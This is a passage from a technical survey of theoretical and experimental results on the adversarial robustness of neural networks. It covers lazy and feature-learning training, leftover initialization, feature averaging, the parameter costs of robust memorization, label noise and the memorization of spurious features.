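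When training starts from zero output, the model learns a tenth of the target and is very flat. When training starts from a random output with twice the target's variance, the model learns the same tenth but also keeps about 90 per cent of the initial function. It then does much worse than predicting zero, and its mean-square steepness is almost twenty times that of the zero-output model. With 100,000 samples, only about 1.5 per cent of the initial function's energy would remain.

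This supports Dohmatob and Bietti's broader concern that a large initialization can make lazy networks less robust. But it doesn't support their claim that the initialization leaves the test error unchanged, because the part of the initial function that survives training adds to both the test error and the sensitivity to input changes.

#### Stopping early

Stopping training early can preserve some of the initialization even when data are unlimited. Dohmatob and Bietti show this for random features in an appendix. They approximate stopping after a time proportional to 1/λ by penalizing the squared distance between the output weights and their initial values, with strength λ. A fraction λ/(λ + μ) of the initial weights then remains along each eigenvector of the feature covariance with eigenvalue μ.

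For the square activation, almost all of these eigenvalues are about 2. With a penalty of λ = 0.5, the contribution of the initial weights shrinks to a fifth of its original size, which adds about 4 per cent of the initial energy. Without a penalty this contribution disappears, and with a very large penalty the network stays untrained. According to the appendix, what remains of the initial weights increases both the test error and the energy.

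An untrained network is unrelated to the target, so its test error is 1 plus its energy. With the initialization above and a target of variance 1, its energy is 2 and its test error is 3. Fully training a network with at least d neurons lowers the energy to 1 and the test error to 0, so the network becomes more robust as well as more accurate. If the target's variance is above about 2, the target is steeper than the initial function, so full training makes the network steeper.

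#### Removing the initialization term

The simplest remedy is to start from zero output. In a random-features model, setting the output weights to zero achieves this, but the tangent kernel depends on those weights. Chizat and colleagues write the tangent kernel of a network that trains both layers as the sum of one kernel per layer. The hidden layer's kernel contains the squares of the output weights, so setting them to zero would leave only the random-features kernel. Duplicating the hidden layer with opposite output weights makes the initial output zero and keeps both kernels, but it doubles the number of neurons. Subtracting a fixed copy of the initial network from the output has the same effect on the function.

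Making the initial output f₀ small also works, although it doesn't remove the term completely. Reducing f₀ by a factor of 10 reduces its surviving energy by a factor of 100. Random signs alone do not make f₀ negligible. With output weights of variance 1/k and the square activation, f₀ still has a variance of about 2 at any network width. Ghorbani and colleagues leave it out of their expansion because they say its terms nearly cancel.

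Shrinking the weights can take the network out of the lazy regime, and multiplying the output by a large constant to keep training lazy also multiplies f₀. Cancelling f₀ exactly avoids this conflict because zero times any constant is zero.

A ridge penalty helps only if it applies to the weights themselves. It then shrinks the part of θ₀ that fitting the data alone would not change, and that part is zero at the minimum of the penalized error. A penalty on the distance from θ₀ does not shrink that part.

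## Are finite networks trained by gradient descent robust, whether lazy or feature-learning?

Finite networks trained by gradient descent are not robust in most settings that theorists have analysed. Wide ReLU networks that stay close to a random initialization keep its steep gradient, and a single gradient step on the input can flip their predictions. ReLU networks that learn features can avoid this problem, but they tend to merge many separate features into one direction, which an adversary can exploit. They are therefore still fragile, although an attack may need a much larger perturbation.

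Most of these results concern classification with labels of +1 and −1, where an attack succeeds if it changes the sign of the output.

### Lazy networks inherit a steep gradient

Wang, Ullah and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, prove that lazily trained ReLU networks are fragile for a reason unrelated to label noise. Their network is

f(x) = (1/√k)·Σⱼ aⱼ·ReLU(wⱼ·x),

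with inputs of length 1. The output signs aⱼ are random and stay fixed. The hidden weight vectors start as standard Gaussian vectors, whose length is about √d, and training may move each of them by at most C/√k, where C is a constant.

For any given input, with high probability over the initialization, one step of order 1/√d along the gradient flips the sign of the output. This holds simultaneously for every network whose weights stay within the allowed distance of their initial values, regardless of the labels or the training algorithm. Even adversarial training therefore cannot produce a robust network within that distance. For any distribution of inputs on the sphere, an adversary can cause errors on at least 90 per cent of inputs with perturbations of order 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors.

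The proof extends a method for untrained random networks. Before training, the output typically has a magnitude of about 0.7. About half the neurons are active at a given input, and their random weight vectors combine to give a gradient with norm about √(d/2). For an MNIST image, with d = 784, this is about 20, so a perturbation along the gradient of 5 per cent of the input's norm changes the output by about 1.

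Training within the allowed distance barely affects this gradient. Moving the active neurons' weights adds a vector of length at most C to it. At most order √k neurons can switch on or off, which changes the gradient by only about k^(−1/4) of its length. Training also changes the output by at most C. The gradient stays nearly constant over a distance of order 1/√d, so the output changes almost linearly over a step of that length.

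Gao and colleagues (2019) proved that adversarial training of wide networks converges, but they assumed that a robust network exists near the initialization. Based on their own result, Wang and colleagues suggest that this assumption may be false, though their setting differs from Gao and colleagues' in some details, such as the smoothness of the activation.

#### What the theorem leaves out

The constant C limits what the network can have learned. By Dohmatob's generalization argument for tangent-kernel models, the weights of the linearized network must move a total distance of at least order √n to fit n noisy labels. If this movement is spread evenly over k neurons, each neuron's weights move about √(n/k), so C would have to grow like √n. The theorem therefore mainly applies to networks that have solved an easier classification problem, not to networks that interpolate ever larger sets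 of random labels.

The theorem, which describes the intermediate regime, also assumes that the hidden weights are independent. Bombari and colleagues break this assumption by duplicating the hidden layer to cancel the initial output, so the theorem does not conflict with their robust tangent-kernel interpolators.

The width k must lie between d^2.4 and a constant times exp(d^0.24). The upper limit eventually outgrows any power of d, but if the constant were 1, it would exceed the lower limit only for d above about 3 million. For d = 784, the lower limit alone is about 9 million neurons. The evidence for networks of ordinary size therefore comes from experiments.

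### How far the weights have to move

Wang and colleagues trained two-layer ReLU networks to distinguish the digits 0 and 1 in MNIST. They varied the image size d from 25 to 784 pixels and the number of neurons k from 1,000 to 100,000, and stopped training if any weight vector moved further than C/√k, with C between 10 and 40. All networks had a test error below 1 per cent. The gradient grew roughly like √d, and the smallest perturbation that flipped a prediction shrank like 1/√d, as the theorem predicts. Networks with a larger C needed larger perturbations, even though their gradients were also larger.

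A further experiment used adversarial training and moved the weights back to within a fixed distance V of their initialization after every step. With k = 1,000 and V ≈ 0.32, accuracy under attack dropped sharply once the perturbation exceeded about 5/√d, and soon reached zero. For full-size images, this threshold is about 18 per cent of the input's length, so the attack is not tiny.

They then fixed the perturbation at 0.2 for full-size images and varied V. When V was slightly above 25/√k, adversarial training produced networks that withstood the attack completely. As V decreased below that threshold, accuracy under attack quickly fell to zero. For 1,000 neurons the threshold is about 0.8, which is less than 3 per cent of the initial length of a weight vector.

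A rough calculation suggests why the threshold lies there. If half the neurons are active, moving every weight vector by V changes the gradient by up to V√k/2, which is 12.5 at the threshold. The gradient at initialization is about 20. Adversarial training thus starts to work roughly when the weights can move far enough to cancel much of the initial gradient. But the task is very easy, and the experiment does not show that ordinary training would make the network robust when the weights can move this far.

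### Random perturbations are a weaker test

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness in deep learning*, reach more favourable conclusions about width, but they consider random perturbations. They average |∇f(x)·Δ| over Δ drawn uniformly from a ball of radius ε. In high dimension, this average is about 0.8·ε‖∇f(x)‖/√d.

They obtain the following upper bounds for lazily trained ReLU networks with L layers of weights, k neurons per hidden layer, one output and inputs of length 1. The three initializations differ only in the variance of the random weights.

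| Initialization | Bound on the average effect divided by ε, up to constants |
|---|---|
| LeCun | (√(L³k/d)·e^(−k/L³) + 1/√d)·(1/√2)^(L−2) |
| He | √(L³k/d)·e^(−k/L³) + 1/√d |
| NTK | √(L³k)·e^(−k/L³) + 1 |

As the width grows, each bound rises until k is about L³/2 and then falls to a constant. Zhu and colleagues conclude that width hurts robustness in small networks and helps in large ones. They call these the under- and over-parameterized regimes, but the bounds do not contain the number of samples n, so they cannot show how much fitting noise reduces robustness.

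The bounds also allow severe fragility. With the NTK initialization, the limit of 1 permits a gradient of order √d, the order Wang and colleagues prove.

The effect of depth depends on the initialization. With the LeCun initialization, the bound shrinks exponentially with depth, but the ReLU also halves the mean square of the signal in every layer. Before training, the output therefore shrinks along with the gradient, so the perturbation needed to flip its sign does not grow. Zhu and colleagues note that this loss of signal makes deep networks hard to train. With the He and NTK initializations, they find that depth reduces robustness at a polynomial rate. In their formulas, this happens only when L³ is comparable to k or larger, because otherwise the exponential factor makes the term containing L negligible.

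One analysis of training outside the lazy regime covers two-layer networks of width k whose initial weights have a standard deviation of k^(−c), with c at least 1.5. If k is much larger than n², the bound on sensitivity falls as the network widens. But it covers only early training, while the outputs are still close to zero. For c = 2, the bound is of order 1/(√n·k^1.5). Unless d is enormous, this implies that the gradient at typical inputs is far too small for a network that has learned to separate the classes.

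Their experiments ran for longer: they trained fully connected networks with 16 to 16,384 neurons per layer on MNIST for 50 epochs. In lazy networks of every depth from 2 to 10, sensitivity to random perturbations rose and then fell as width increased. Two-layer networks outside the lazy regime were much less sensitive than lazy ones, and their sensitivity fell steadily with width. This is evidence that feature learning reduces the average gradient, but the measure does not adjust for output size, so it does not show how far an input is from the decision boundary.

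### Feature learning with nearly orthogonal inputs

*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) shows that feature-learning networks can be fragile even when robust networks exist. The paper considers n training inputs of length √d that are nearly orthogonal, with a fixed share of each label. Inputs with opposite labels are then about √(2d) apart. A network with one neuron per input can classify the data so that an adversary needs a perturbation of order √d to change its prediction, the best possible order.

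Gradient descent finds a different network. The logistic loss keeps falling as the outputs grow, so the weights grow without limit, but their direction settles. Lyu and Li, and Ji and Telgarsky, proved that for infinitesimally small steps this direction satisfies the first-order conditions for minimizing the length of the parameter vector subject to yᵢf(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training input. This requires only that the network at some point classifies all the training data correctly.

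Vardi and colleagues prove that every two-layer ReLU network satisfying these conditions is fragile at every training input. The adversarial perturbation has length of order √(d/n), which is 1/√n of the input's length. It points along Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ, so the same perturbation, up to sign, works for all training inputs and for every network that training might reach. The result holds for any width, but it requires n to be at most about d/3 for exactly orthogonal inputs and at most of order √d/log d for random ones.

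#### Why short parameter vectors are fragile

Their illustration uses d orthogonal inputs, each along its own coordinate axis, with half in each class. A robust network can fit them with one neuron per input and a negative bias on each neuron, like the localized construction of Bubeck and colleagues. Removing the biases and halving the hidden weights shortens the parameter vector without changing the outputs at the training inputs. But each training input then lies exactly at the threshold of all the other neurons, so a tiny shift can activate hundreds of them at once. Merging the neurons of each class into one shortens the parameter vector further.

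The table gives results for d = 1,000. The parameter lengths assume that each neuron's weights in the two layers have equal length, which makes the parameter vector as short as possible without changing the function. The last column gives the length of the shortest perturbation that brings the output from +1 or −1 to zero. For comparison, the inputs have length 32, and half the distance between two of them is 22.

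| Network | Squared parameter length | Perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron per input, with bias | 2,004 | 15.8 |
| One neuron per input, no bias | 63 | 1.4 |
| One neuron per class, no bias | 2.8 | 1.0 |

Shortening the parameter vector therefore makes this network less robust. In a linear classifier, the shortest weight vector that satisfies the constraints also puts the decision boundary as far as possible from the data. But in a network, the constraint is on the size of the output, which a short parameter vector can make large by adding up contributions from many directions.

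#### Experiments on random labels

Vardi and colleagues tested the attack on inputs drawn uniformly from a sphere and given random labels, so the networks interpolated pure noise. The input dimension d ranged from 100 to 1,000, and the number of samples ranged from d^0.5 to d^1.5, well beyond the theorem's limit. In every setting, a single perturbation much shorter than √d flipped the classification of every training input whose output was close to the minimum. These inputs made up at least 92 per cent of the training data. When the number of samples equalled d, changing the width from 100 to 8,000 neurons made almost no difference.

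Relative to the input's length, the attack is of the same order as the attack on minimum-norm linear regression fit to noise, whose sensitivity is about √n when d is well above n. Feature learning therefore does not improve the dependence on n here. The finding on width also shows the limits of the universal law and the 2020 conjecture. With 8,000 neurons and at most 1,000 samples, a network with a bounded Lipschitz constant can fit the labels, but gradient descent does not find such a network.

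### Clusters without label noise

Vardi and colleagues prove fragility only at the training inputs. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to new inputs and to datasets with far more samples than dimensions. Its inputs form q clusters with nearly orthogonal centres of length √d. Inputs within a cluster follow a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation at most 1 in each direction and share a label, so there is no label noise.

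If training ends at a network that satisfies the same first-order conditions, the network classifies new inputs almost perfectly, whatever its width. This takes only about q training samples, up to logarithmic factors, which is roughly enough to include every cluster. But a perturbation of order √(d/q) flips the network's prediction at almost every new input, even though flipping the prediction of a network with one neuron per cluster would take a perturbation larger than √d/8.

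The cause is again that many directions add up. The linear classifier with weights Σⱼ yⱼμⱼ/d, where μⱼ is the centre of cluster j and yⱼ its label, outputs about yⱼ on cluster j. Its gradient has length √(q/d) because all q centres contribute to it. Frei and colleagues show that trained ReLU networks, although nonlinear, remain sensitive to all q directions. A robust network would respond only to the direction of the cluster that the input came from.

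With 25 orthogonal clusters in 10,000 dimensions, two centres are 141 apart, so an ideal decision boundary would be 71 from each. The linear classifier's boundary is only 20 away.

The length of the attack depends on the number of clusters but not on the number of samples, so collecting more data from the same clusters does not help. Fitting noise does not explain the problem either, because a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training input also fits all the data, yet flipping its prediction takes a perturbation of order √d when the clusters are tight.

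The theorem applies mainly to very high dimensions. For two clusters with a standard deviation of 1 and exactly orthogonal centres, its assumptions require about 1.4 million dimensions. Tight clusters need far fewer dimensions, and the example with 25 clusters meets the condition on the data if each cluster's standard deviation is 0.01.

### Feature averaging and finer labels

The first-order conditions hold exactly only after infinitely long training, and they do not specify the final network's form. *Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) analyses gradient descent over a finite number of steps. The analysis uses exactly orthogonal cluster centres, a standard deviation of 1, small initial weights and fixed output weights.

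They find that every neuron with a positive output weight ends up pointing along the average of all the positive cluster centres, and every neuron with a negative output weight along the average of the negative ones. The network then computes nearly the same function as a network with one neuron per class, however many neurons it has. It classifies new inputs almost perfectly, but its accuracy under attacks of order √(d/q) is close to zero.

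Each gradient descent step adds to a neuron's weights a combination of the training inputs on which the neuron is active. Since all positive clusters have the same label, the network can classify them correctly without its neurons separating them. This averaging of inputs appears early in training, so stopping once the network classifies well does not avoid it.

Li and colleagues say this result settles, in a slightly modified setting, a conjecture from *Can implicit bias imply adversarial robustness?* (Min and Vidal, 2024). Min and Vidal supported the conjecture with simulations on synthetic data, and they trained both layers of their networks.

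#### Labels for each cluster

Training on the same data produces a robust network if the labels identify the clusters. Li and colleagues train a network to predict which of the q clusters an input belongs to. They then classify the input as positive or negative by comparing the total probability the network assigns to the positive clusters with the total it assigns to the negative ones. Each neuron aligns with a single cluster centre, and the classifier withstands perturbations of order √d.

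Finer labels do not guarantee this outcome. Li and colleagues construct a network that also predicts the clusters almost perfectly and has a tiny training loss, but whose neurons each contain the sum of all centres in their class. This network is as fragile as the one trained on two labels. Robustness therefore depends on gradient descent reaching the separated solution, which it does in this setting.

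The theorem assumes that d is at least of order q¹⁰, which for 10 clusters would be 10 billion dimensions if the constant were 1. The experiments suggest that the effect also occurs in far fewer dimensions. With 10 synthetic clusters in 3,072 dimensions, two-label training aligned each neuron about equally with all five centres of its class, while ten-label training aligned each neuron with one centre. The same pattern appeared in the last layers of a pretrained image network on CIFAR-10, with the average representation of each class as its centre.

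Li and colleagues also trained deep image networks from scratch on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using either the original ten labels or two merged classes, which for MNIST were odd and even digits. On the two-class task, the networks trained on ten labels kept more accuracy as the perturbations grew. This supports the practical recommendation, but not necessarily the mechanism, since ten labels also give a deep network more information in other ways.

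### Directions that the data do not cover

Weights can also keep part of their initialization when they move a long way. In *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) assume that all inputs lie in a (d − ℓ)-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional input space. Gradient descent moves the hidden weights only within this subspace, so their components in the ℓ orthogonal directions keep their random initial values.

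In their network, hidden weights start with length about 1 and output weights are fixed at ±1/√k. The gradient in the ℓ empty directions has length about √(ℓ/d) times the square root of the share of active neurons. If half the dimensions are empty and half the neurons are active, the length is about 0.5. When inputs have length √d and outputs grow only like a power of log d, a perturbation much shorter than the input can flip the prediction. This perturbation moves the input away from all the data, so it does not bring the input closer to the other class.

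Melamed and colleagues prove that such an attack exists, and that its length is of order √(d/ℓ) times the output if a fixed share of the neurons is active with output weights opposing the prediction. The constants are large. If half the dimensions are empty and a quarter of the neurons meet this condition, the bound on the attack's length is 64 times the output. The number of empty dimensions must also exceed 32(k − 1)·log(k²d), which is about 4,000 for a network of only 10 neurons in 10,000 dimensions. The result on the gradient does not limit the width in this way.

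In this setting, Melamed and colleagues show that smaller initial weights, or a large enough penalty on the squared weights, make the network more robust to changes in the empty directions. Smaller initial weights leave smaller weight components in these directions, and the penalty shrinks those components during training, just as it shrinks the leftover initialization in linear models.

Real images meet this assumption only approximately. The leading 86 of 784 dimensions account for 90 per cent of the variance in MNIST, and the leading 98 of 3,072 do so in CIFAR-10. Training can change the weights in the remaining directions, but the data provide only a weak signal there.

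Small initial weights do not prevent feature averaging. The theorem of Li and colleagues assumes a small initialization, and the averaging attack perturbs the input along a combination of the cluster centres, which is a direction the data cover.

### Comparing the regimes on the same data

These theorems make different assumptions, so they can't be used to rank lazy and feature-learning networks directly. But the sizes of the attacks can be compared as fractions of the input's length. The attack is of order 1/√d for a lazy network that keeps its initial function, and of order 1/√q for a feature-learning network trained on clustered data. In the example with q = 25 clusters in d = 10,000 dimensions, these are 1 and 20 per cent, before constants. Even with the factor of 5 from the MNIST experiments, the lazy network would be more fragile.

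Much of this difference may come from the initial function rather than the lack of feature learning. We can check this on the 1,000 orthogonal inputs from the earlier table, because the tangent kernel gives an explicit formula for an infinitely wide lazy network that starts from zero output. With ReLU activation, the shortest perturbation of a training input that brings the output to zero has length 2.0. This is twice the length for a feature-learning network that has averaged each class, but still much shorter than the inputs, which have length 32.

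With the square activation, the lazy network requires a perturbation of 22.4, which is the best possible because it is half the distance between two inputs. Its output is Σⱼ yⱼ(xⱼ·x/d)², so small shifts along many directions are squared and cannot add up to a large change. They do add up with the ReLU, because its tangent kernel has a linear part. In this example, the activation matters far more than whether training is lazy.

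The advantage of the square activation should hold for new inputs from tight clusters, since these lie close to the training data. It does not hold for inputs spread uniformly over a sphere, as in the earlier example with this activation. It also disappears if two clusters with opposite labels are centred at μ and −μ, because this model gives the same output at both centres.

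## What do the results imply about memorization in finite networks?

Memorizing noisy labels does not by itself make a finite network fragile. If the inputs are well separated, a large enough network can fit any labels and stay stable around each training input. But training may not find such a network, and its existence doesn't show that trained networks are robust on real data. Robustness on real data depends largely on how close mislabelled examples lie to ordinary ones.

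### Robust networks that memorize

The simplest construction gives each training input its own neuron, which Dohmatob notes is possible whenever k is at least n. The localized ReLU network of Bubeck and colleagues does this. If its neurons are changed to the less steep 2·ReLU(xᵢ·x − 0.5), and the inputs are random with length 1 in very high dimension, its output keeps the right sign within almost 0.5 of each training input. Two such inputs are about 1.41 apart, so no classifier could guarantee the right sign beyond a distance of about 0.71.

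Each neuron has d hidden weights, a bias and an output weight. For a dataset with the size and pixel count of MNIST, the network has about 47 million parameters, which is of order nd, as the universal law requires. It outputs zero at almost every new input, so it stores the labels without learning anything else.

Memorization needs far fewer parameters when it doesn't have to be robust. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021), in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks*, construct networks that fit n separated points with about √n parameters, up to logarithmic factors. For n = 60,000, √n is about 245. So few parameters can suffice because each weight has many digits. Random binary labels for n points contain n bits, so √n weights must hold about √n bits each. Yang and Yang (2026), in *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth*, show that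 width and depth can substitute for each other. For typical separations between points, their product must be of order √n, again up to logarithmic factors.

#### The cost of a larger radius

*The Cost of Robustness* (Kim, Moon and Yun, 2025) bounds the number of parameters a ReLU network needs to return the correct label everywhere within a given radius of each training input. The radius can be at most half the distance between the two closest inputs with different labels, and τ is the required radius as a fraction of that maximum. The table applies the bounds to n = 60,000 and d = 784. It leaves out constants and logarithms, so only the orders of magnitude matter.

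| τ | Parameters that some dataset requires | Parameters that suffice for every dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0000001 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.007 | 1,100 | 27,000 |
| 0.1 | 7,200 | 3.7 million |
| 0.5 | 150,000 | 2.3 billion |

At τ = 0.007, the upper bound allows an arbitrarily small share of errors within each ball. A tiny radius requires nothing extra, but at useful radii the bounds differ by a factor of thousands.

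The constructions first project the inputs onto a random subspace of m dimensions. This multiplies distances between inputs by about √(m/d) but leaves the radius of the balls around them unchanged, so the balls stay apart only if τ is below about √(m/d). For small τ, a subspace of about log n dimensions is enough. The network then divides this subspace into a grid, numbers the cells and memorizes a label for each occupied cell. For larger τ, m must grow like τ²d, and the parameter count grows like m² for each sample.

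Part of the lower bound, like the √(d/k) bound on the Lipschitz constant, relies on the fact that only movement within the span of the first layer's weight vectors changes the output. Suppose the d unit coordinate vectors are labeled +1 and the origin −1. With m neurons in the first layer, projecting a coordinate vector onto the span keeps, on average, only m/d of its squared length. At least one coordinate vector is therefore within √(m/d) of a point where the network gives the same output as at the origin. For the network to label the balls around that vector and the origin differently, m must be at least τ²d, or 196 neurons for τ = 0.5 and d = 784.

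These bounds are compatible with the universal law because a robust memorizer can be arbitrarily steep between the balls. Kim and colleagues' upper bounds also hold for every dataset, not only those with random inputs and noisy labels.

#### Width and depth

*Logarithmic Width Suffices for Robust Memorization* (Egosi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2025) shows that a network narrower than the input dimension must widen like log n to keep the radius from shrinking as the dataset size n grows. At any fixed width k, the guaranteed radius falls like n^(−2/k). The memorizing networks that use only about √n parameters have a width of 12, so they cannot stay robust as the dataset grows.

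This limit is asymptotic. With the published constant, the impossibility result for width 12 rules out a radius only when n exceeds about 10²². A network slightly wider than the input can reach any radius below the maximum, but the construction has depth of order nd·log d. For a dataset the size of MNIST, this is hundreds of millions of layers, ignoring constant factors.

Theorems on trained two-layer networks show that gradient descent can settle on a fragile solution even when the same architecture has a robust one. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues, 2020) reports the same tendency in two-dimensional examples without label noise. Standard training produced much simpler decision boundaries, with much smaller margins, than a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training input.

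### Noisy labels among similar inputs

Label noise can also prevent robust memorization. If a mislabelled image closely resembles correctly labelled ones, the distance between differently labelled inputs is tiny, so even τ close to 1 gives a negligible radius.

Sanyal and colleagues prove a version of this for every classifier that fits the training labels. Suppose the data fall into N balls of radius s, each with a single true class, and random errors flip a share η of the training labels. With enough samples, every ball contains a mislabelled training input. An adversary can then move any input in a ball by at most 2s to reach a point that the classifier gets wrong.

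For 10 equally likely balls and 1 per cent of labels flipped, about 6,900 samples make every input vulnerable with 99 per cent probability, regardless of the network's size. The result is strong only when s is small compared with the distance between classes. The number of small balls needed to cover a sphere grows exponentially with its dimension, so the theorem does not conflict with tangent-kernel models that fit noisy labels exactly and remain robust on data from a high-dimensional sphere.

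#### Experiments with flipped labels

Sanyal and colleagues created 4,000 training inputs by adding Gaussian noise to the pixels of two MNIST images, a 0 and a 1. They flipped some of the labels and trained a four-layer fully connected network. The adversary could change each pixel by about a quarter of its range. The network could not fit the flipped labels when the noise was small, and its error stayed low even under attack. It fitted them all when the noise variance was 1. For some shares of flipped labels, its ordinary test error then stayed near zero while its error under attack rose sharply. A convolutional network trained on all of MNIST behaved similarly.

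The flipped labels also took longer to fit. In the two-image test, the network had learned a good boundary by iteration 20 and was much less vulnerable then than at iteration 160, when it had fitted the noise. This supports early stopping as a defence when labels are noisy.

Adversarial training left some label noise unfitted in an experiment by Sanyal and colleagues, who assigned random labels to 15 per cent of MNIST. A network trained in the ordinary way fitted every training label, while an adversarially trained one misclassified 997 training images, 994 of which had randomized labels. If the experiment used all 60,000 training images, about 8,100 of the random labels were wrong, and the adversarially trained network still fitted nearly nine tenths of those.

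Adversarial training can also leave rare, correctly labelled examples unfitted. For ResNet-50, a deep image network, ordinary training reached 99.98 per cent accuracy on the training data and 95.25 per cent on test data. Strong adversarial training reached only 86.03 and 81.62 per cent. The misclassified training images included unusual ones with close counterparts in the test set, so failing to fit them reduced accuracy on new images.

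#### How general the effect of noise is

*A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, a 2022 paper that strengthens the theorem of Sanyal and colleagues, reports that naturally occurring label errors harmed robustness less than uniformly random ones. Experiments that flip labels at random may therefore overstate the damage from ordinary labelling mistakes.

*The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) reports that fitting noise can harm robustness even when the true function is robust and the model's ordinary error remains low. But *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification* (Chen, Cao and Gu, 2021) proves that adversarially trained linear classifiers can fit noisy data from a mixture of two classes and still have nearly optimal error under moderate attacks. Whether a model that fits noise is robust therefore also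 depends on the data distribution, the training method and the size of the attack.

Sanyal and colleagues found that networks remained vulnerable to small input changes even without label noise, and that training on finer labels helped. They trained a ResNet-50 on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, an image dataset, and combined its outputs into broader categories. At every attack size tested, this network made fewer errors than one trained directly on the broader categories. This agrees with the theory of feature averaging.

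### Fragility without label noise

The lower bounds on the gradient all rely on noise, but overfitting can make linear regression less robust even when every label is correct. *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* gives an exact formula for this effect. The inputs are standard Gaussian, the labels are β·x with ‖β‖ = 1, and the adversary may move an input by up to r in any direction perpendicular to β, which does not change the true label.

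Let a be the error in the fitted weights along β, and b the length of their component perpendicular to β. The ordinary squared error is M² = a² + b². Under attack it becomes

M² + r²b² + 2√(2/π)·rbM.

The perpendicular component therefore contributes more to the model's error under attack than the error along β does. A ridge penalty shrinks the perpendicular component but makes the model underestimate the true signal. The table gives the formula's values for d = 4n and r = 0.4. With n = 1,000, the size of this attack is less than 1 per cent of a typical input's length.

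| Model | Ordinary error | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum-norm interpolator | 0.75 | 1.02 |
| Ridge regression, penalty 3.5 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| Predict zero | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Interpolation gives the lowest ordinary error but does worse than predicting zero under attack. The interpolator's gradient has a length of only 0.5, half that of the true function, but most of it, a component of length 0.43, points in directions that are irrelevant to the label. A small gradient therefore isn't enough for robustness if most of it lies in such directions.

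The same paper found a similar effect in adversarially trained logistic regression with 1,000 samples and 8,000 dimensions. Once the classifier withstood every attack on the training data, lowering the ridge penalty much further made it worse on new data. The training attacks pushed about 8 per cent of inputs across the true boundary, which could have introduced noise, but the effect remained when the attacks could not cross that boundary. Shallow networks that distinguished the digits 1 and 3 in a cleaned version of MNIST were also more robust when training stopped early.

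When logistic regression had no ridge penalty, flipping a moderate share of the labels lowered its error under attack, because the classifier could no longer fit all the data. This does not contradict the theorems about fitting noise, which concern models that do fit it. A well-chosen ridge penalty still worked better than flipping labels.

### When data have few effective dimensions

The dimension in the universal law measures how strongly smooth functions concentrate around their mean. It can be far lower than the number of pixels. Bubeck and Sellke cite estimates slightly above 10 for MNIST and about 40 for ImageNet. Multiplying the MNIST estimate by the number of images gives at least 600,000 parameters. In the experiments they discuss, robust accuracy jumped at about 200,000 parameters, while the rule of one parameter per equation would predict only about 10,000.

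ImageNet shows how uncertain such figures are. The full collection has about 14 million images, so 40 dimensions would imply roughly 560 million parameters, whereas Bubeck and Sellke estimated 10 to 100 billion. The estimates can differ this much because intrinsic dimension measures the number of directions in which data vary, but not how far they vary. A sphere of radius ½ concentrates like a sphere of radius 1 with four times as many dimensions, so data that vary little can have a larger effective dimension in the law.

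The robust-training experiments also limited the change to each pixel, but the law uses Euclidean distance. With 784 pixels, a limit of 0.3 per pixel permits a Euclidean change of up to 8.4. Theory published since the 2021 estimates keeps the basic requirement, which *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* still puts at order nd, but it does not give a reliable value of d for a particular dataset.

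A low effective dimension reduces the number of parameters the law requires, but it can make robust interpolation harder at every network size. With fewer dimensions, the training inputs lie closer together, which raises the general lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. This bound is of order n^(1/d), which is about 1.01 for MNIST's 784 pixels and about 3 for 10 effective dimensions. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* concludes that no interpolating function can have a bounded Lipschitz constant once n grows faster than exponentially in d.

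Real datasets also have too few dimensions for the main theorems on linearized models to apply. Both the robustness guarantee for even activations and the √n lower bound for infinitely wide kernels require the number of samples n to be at most about the input dimension d, but MNIST has 77 images per pixel and about 6,000 per effective dimension.

### Remembering irrelevant parts of a training sample

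A network can also memorize by associating an irrelevant part of an input with its label. In *How Spurious Features Are Memorized*, Bombari and Mondelli (2024) study this in random-features and tangent-kernel models. Each input combines a core part, which determines the label, with an independent, irrelevant part, such as the background of a photograph. After training, they replace the core part of a training input but keep its background. If the output still correlates with the original label, the model has memorized the background.

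#### Stability and feature alignment

The stability of a model with respect to a training input z₁ is the difference between the trained model and one trained on all the other samples. This difference isolates the influence of z₁. At z₁ itself, it equals the second model's prediction error, because the full model fits the label of z₁ exactly. The square of this error, averaged over samples, is the ordinary test error.

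At another input z, the difference is the same error multiplied by the feature alignment F(z, z₁). This is because adding z₁ to the training set changes the minimum-norm weights only along the part of Φ(z₁) that lies outside the span of the other training features. F(z, z₁) is the dot product of Φ(z) with this part, divided by the part's squared length.

Now let z be the altered input that shares only its background with z₁. Bombari and Mondelli prove that its alignment approaches a constant γ in high dimension. The covariance between the model's output at z and the original label is then at most

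γ·√(test error)·√(label variance).

A model therefore retains less of the background if it generalizes better or if its features depend less on the background alone.

For tangent-kernel models, γ has an explicit formula. Let α be the background's share of the input dimensions, and expand σ′ in Hermite polynomials, a standard set of uncorrelated polynomials for Gaussian variables. If cₗ is the coefficient of degree ℓ, then

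γ = α·(c₁²α + c₂²α² + …)/(c₁² + c₂² + …).

For random features, they prove only that γ lies between a similar positive expression and 1. If the background makes up half the input and σ′ contains only a constant and a linear term, γ is 0.25. If a degree-7 term replaces the linear one, γ falls to about 0.004, because higher-degree features change more when part of the input changes.

Bombari and Mondelli tested this on MNIST and CIFAR-10 by surrounding each image with random noise and then showing the trained model only the noise. With more training samples, test accuracy rose and the model recovered fewer training labels from the noise. Models whose activations put more weight on high-degree terms also recovered fewer labels. Fully connected, convolutional and ResNet networks showed the same link between better generalization and weaker memorization, although the theorems do not cover these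 networks.

#### Why low sensitivity does not prevent this

Sensitivity is about small changes to a new input, while memorization of a background is about an altered training input, which may be far from the original. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other, as the earlier example with the square activation shows.

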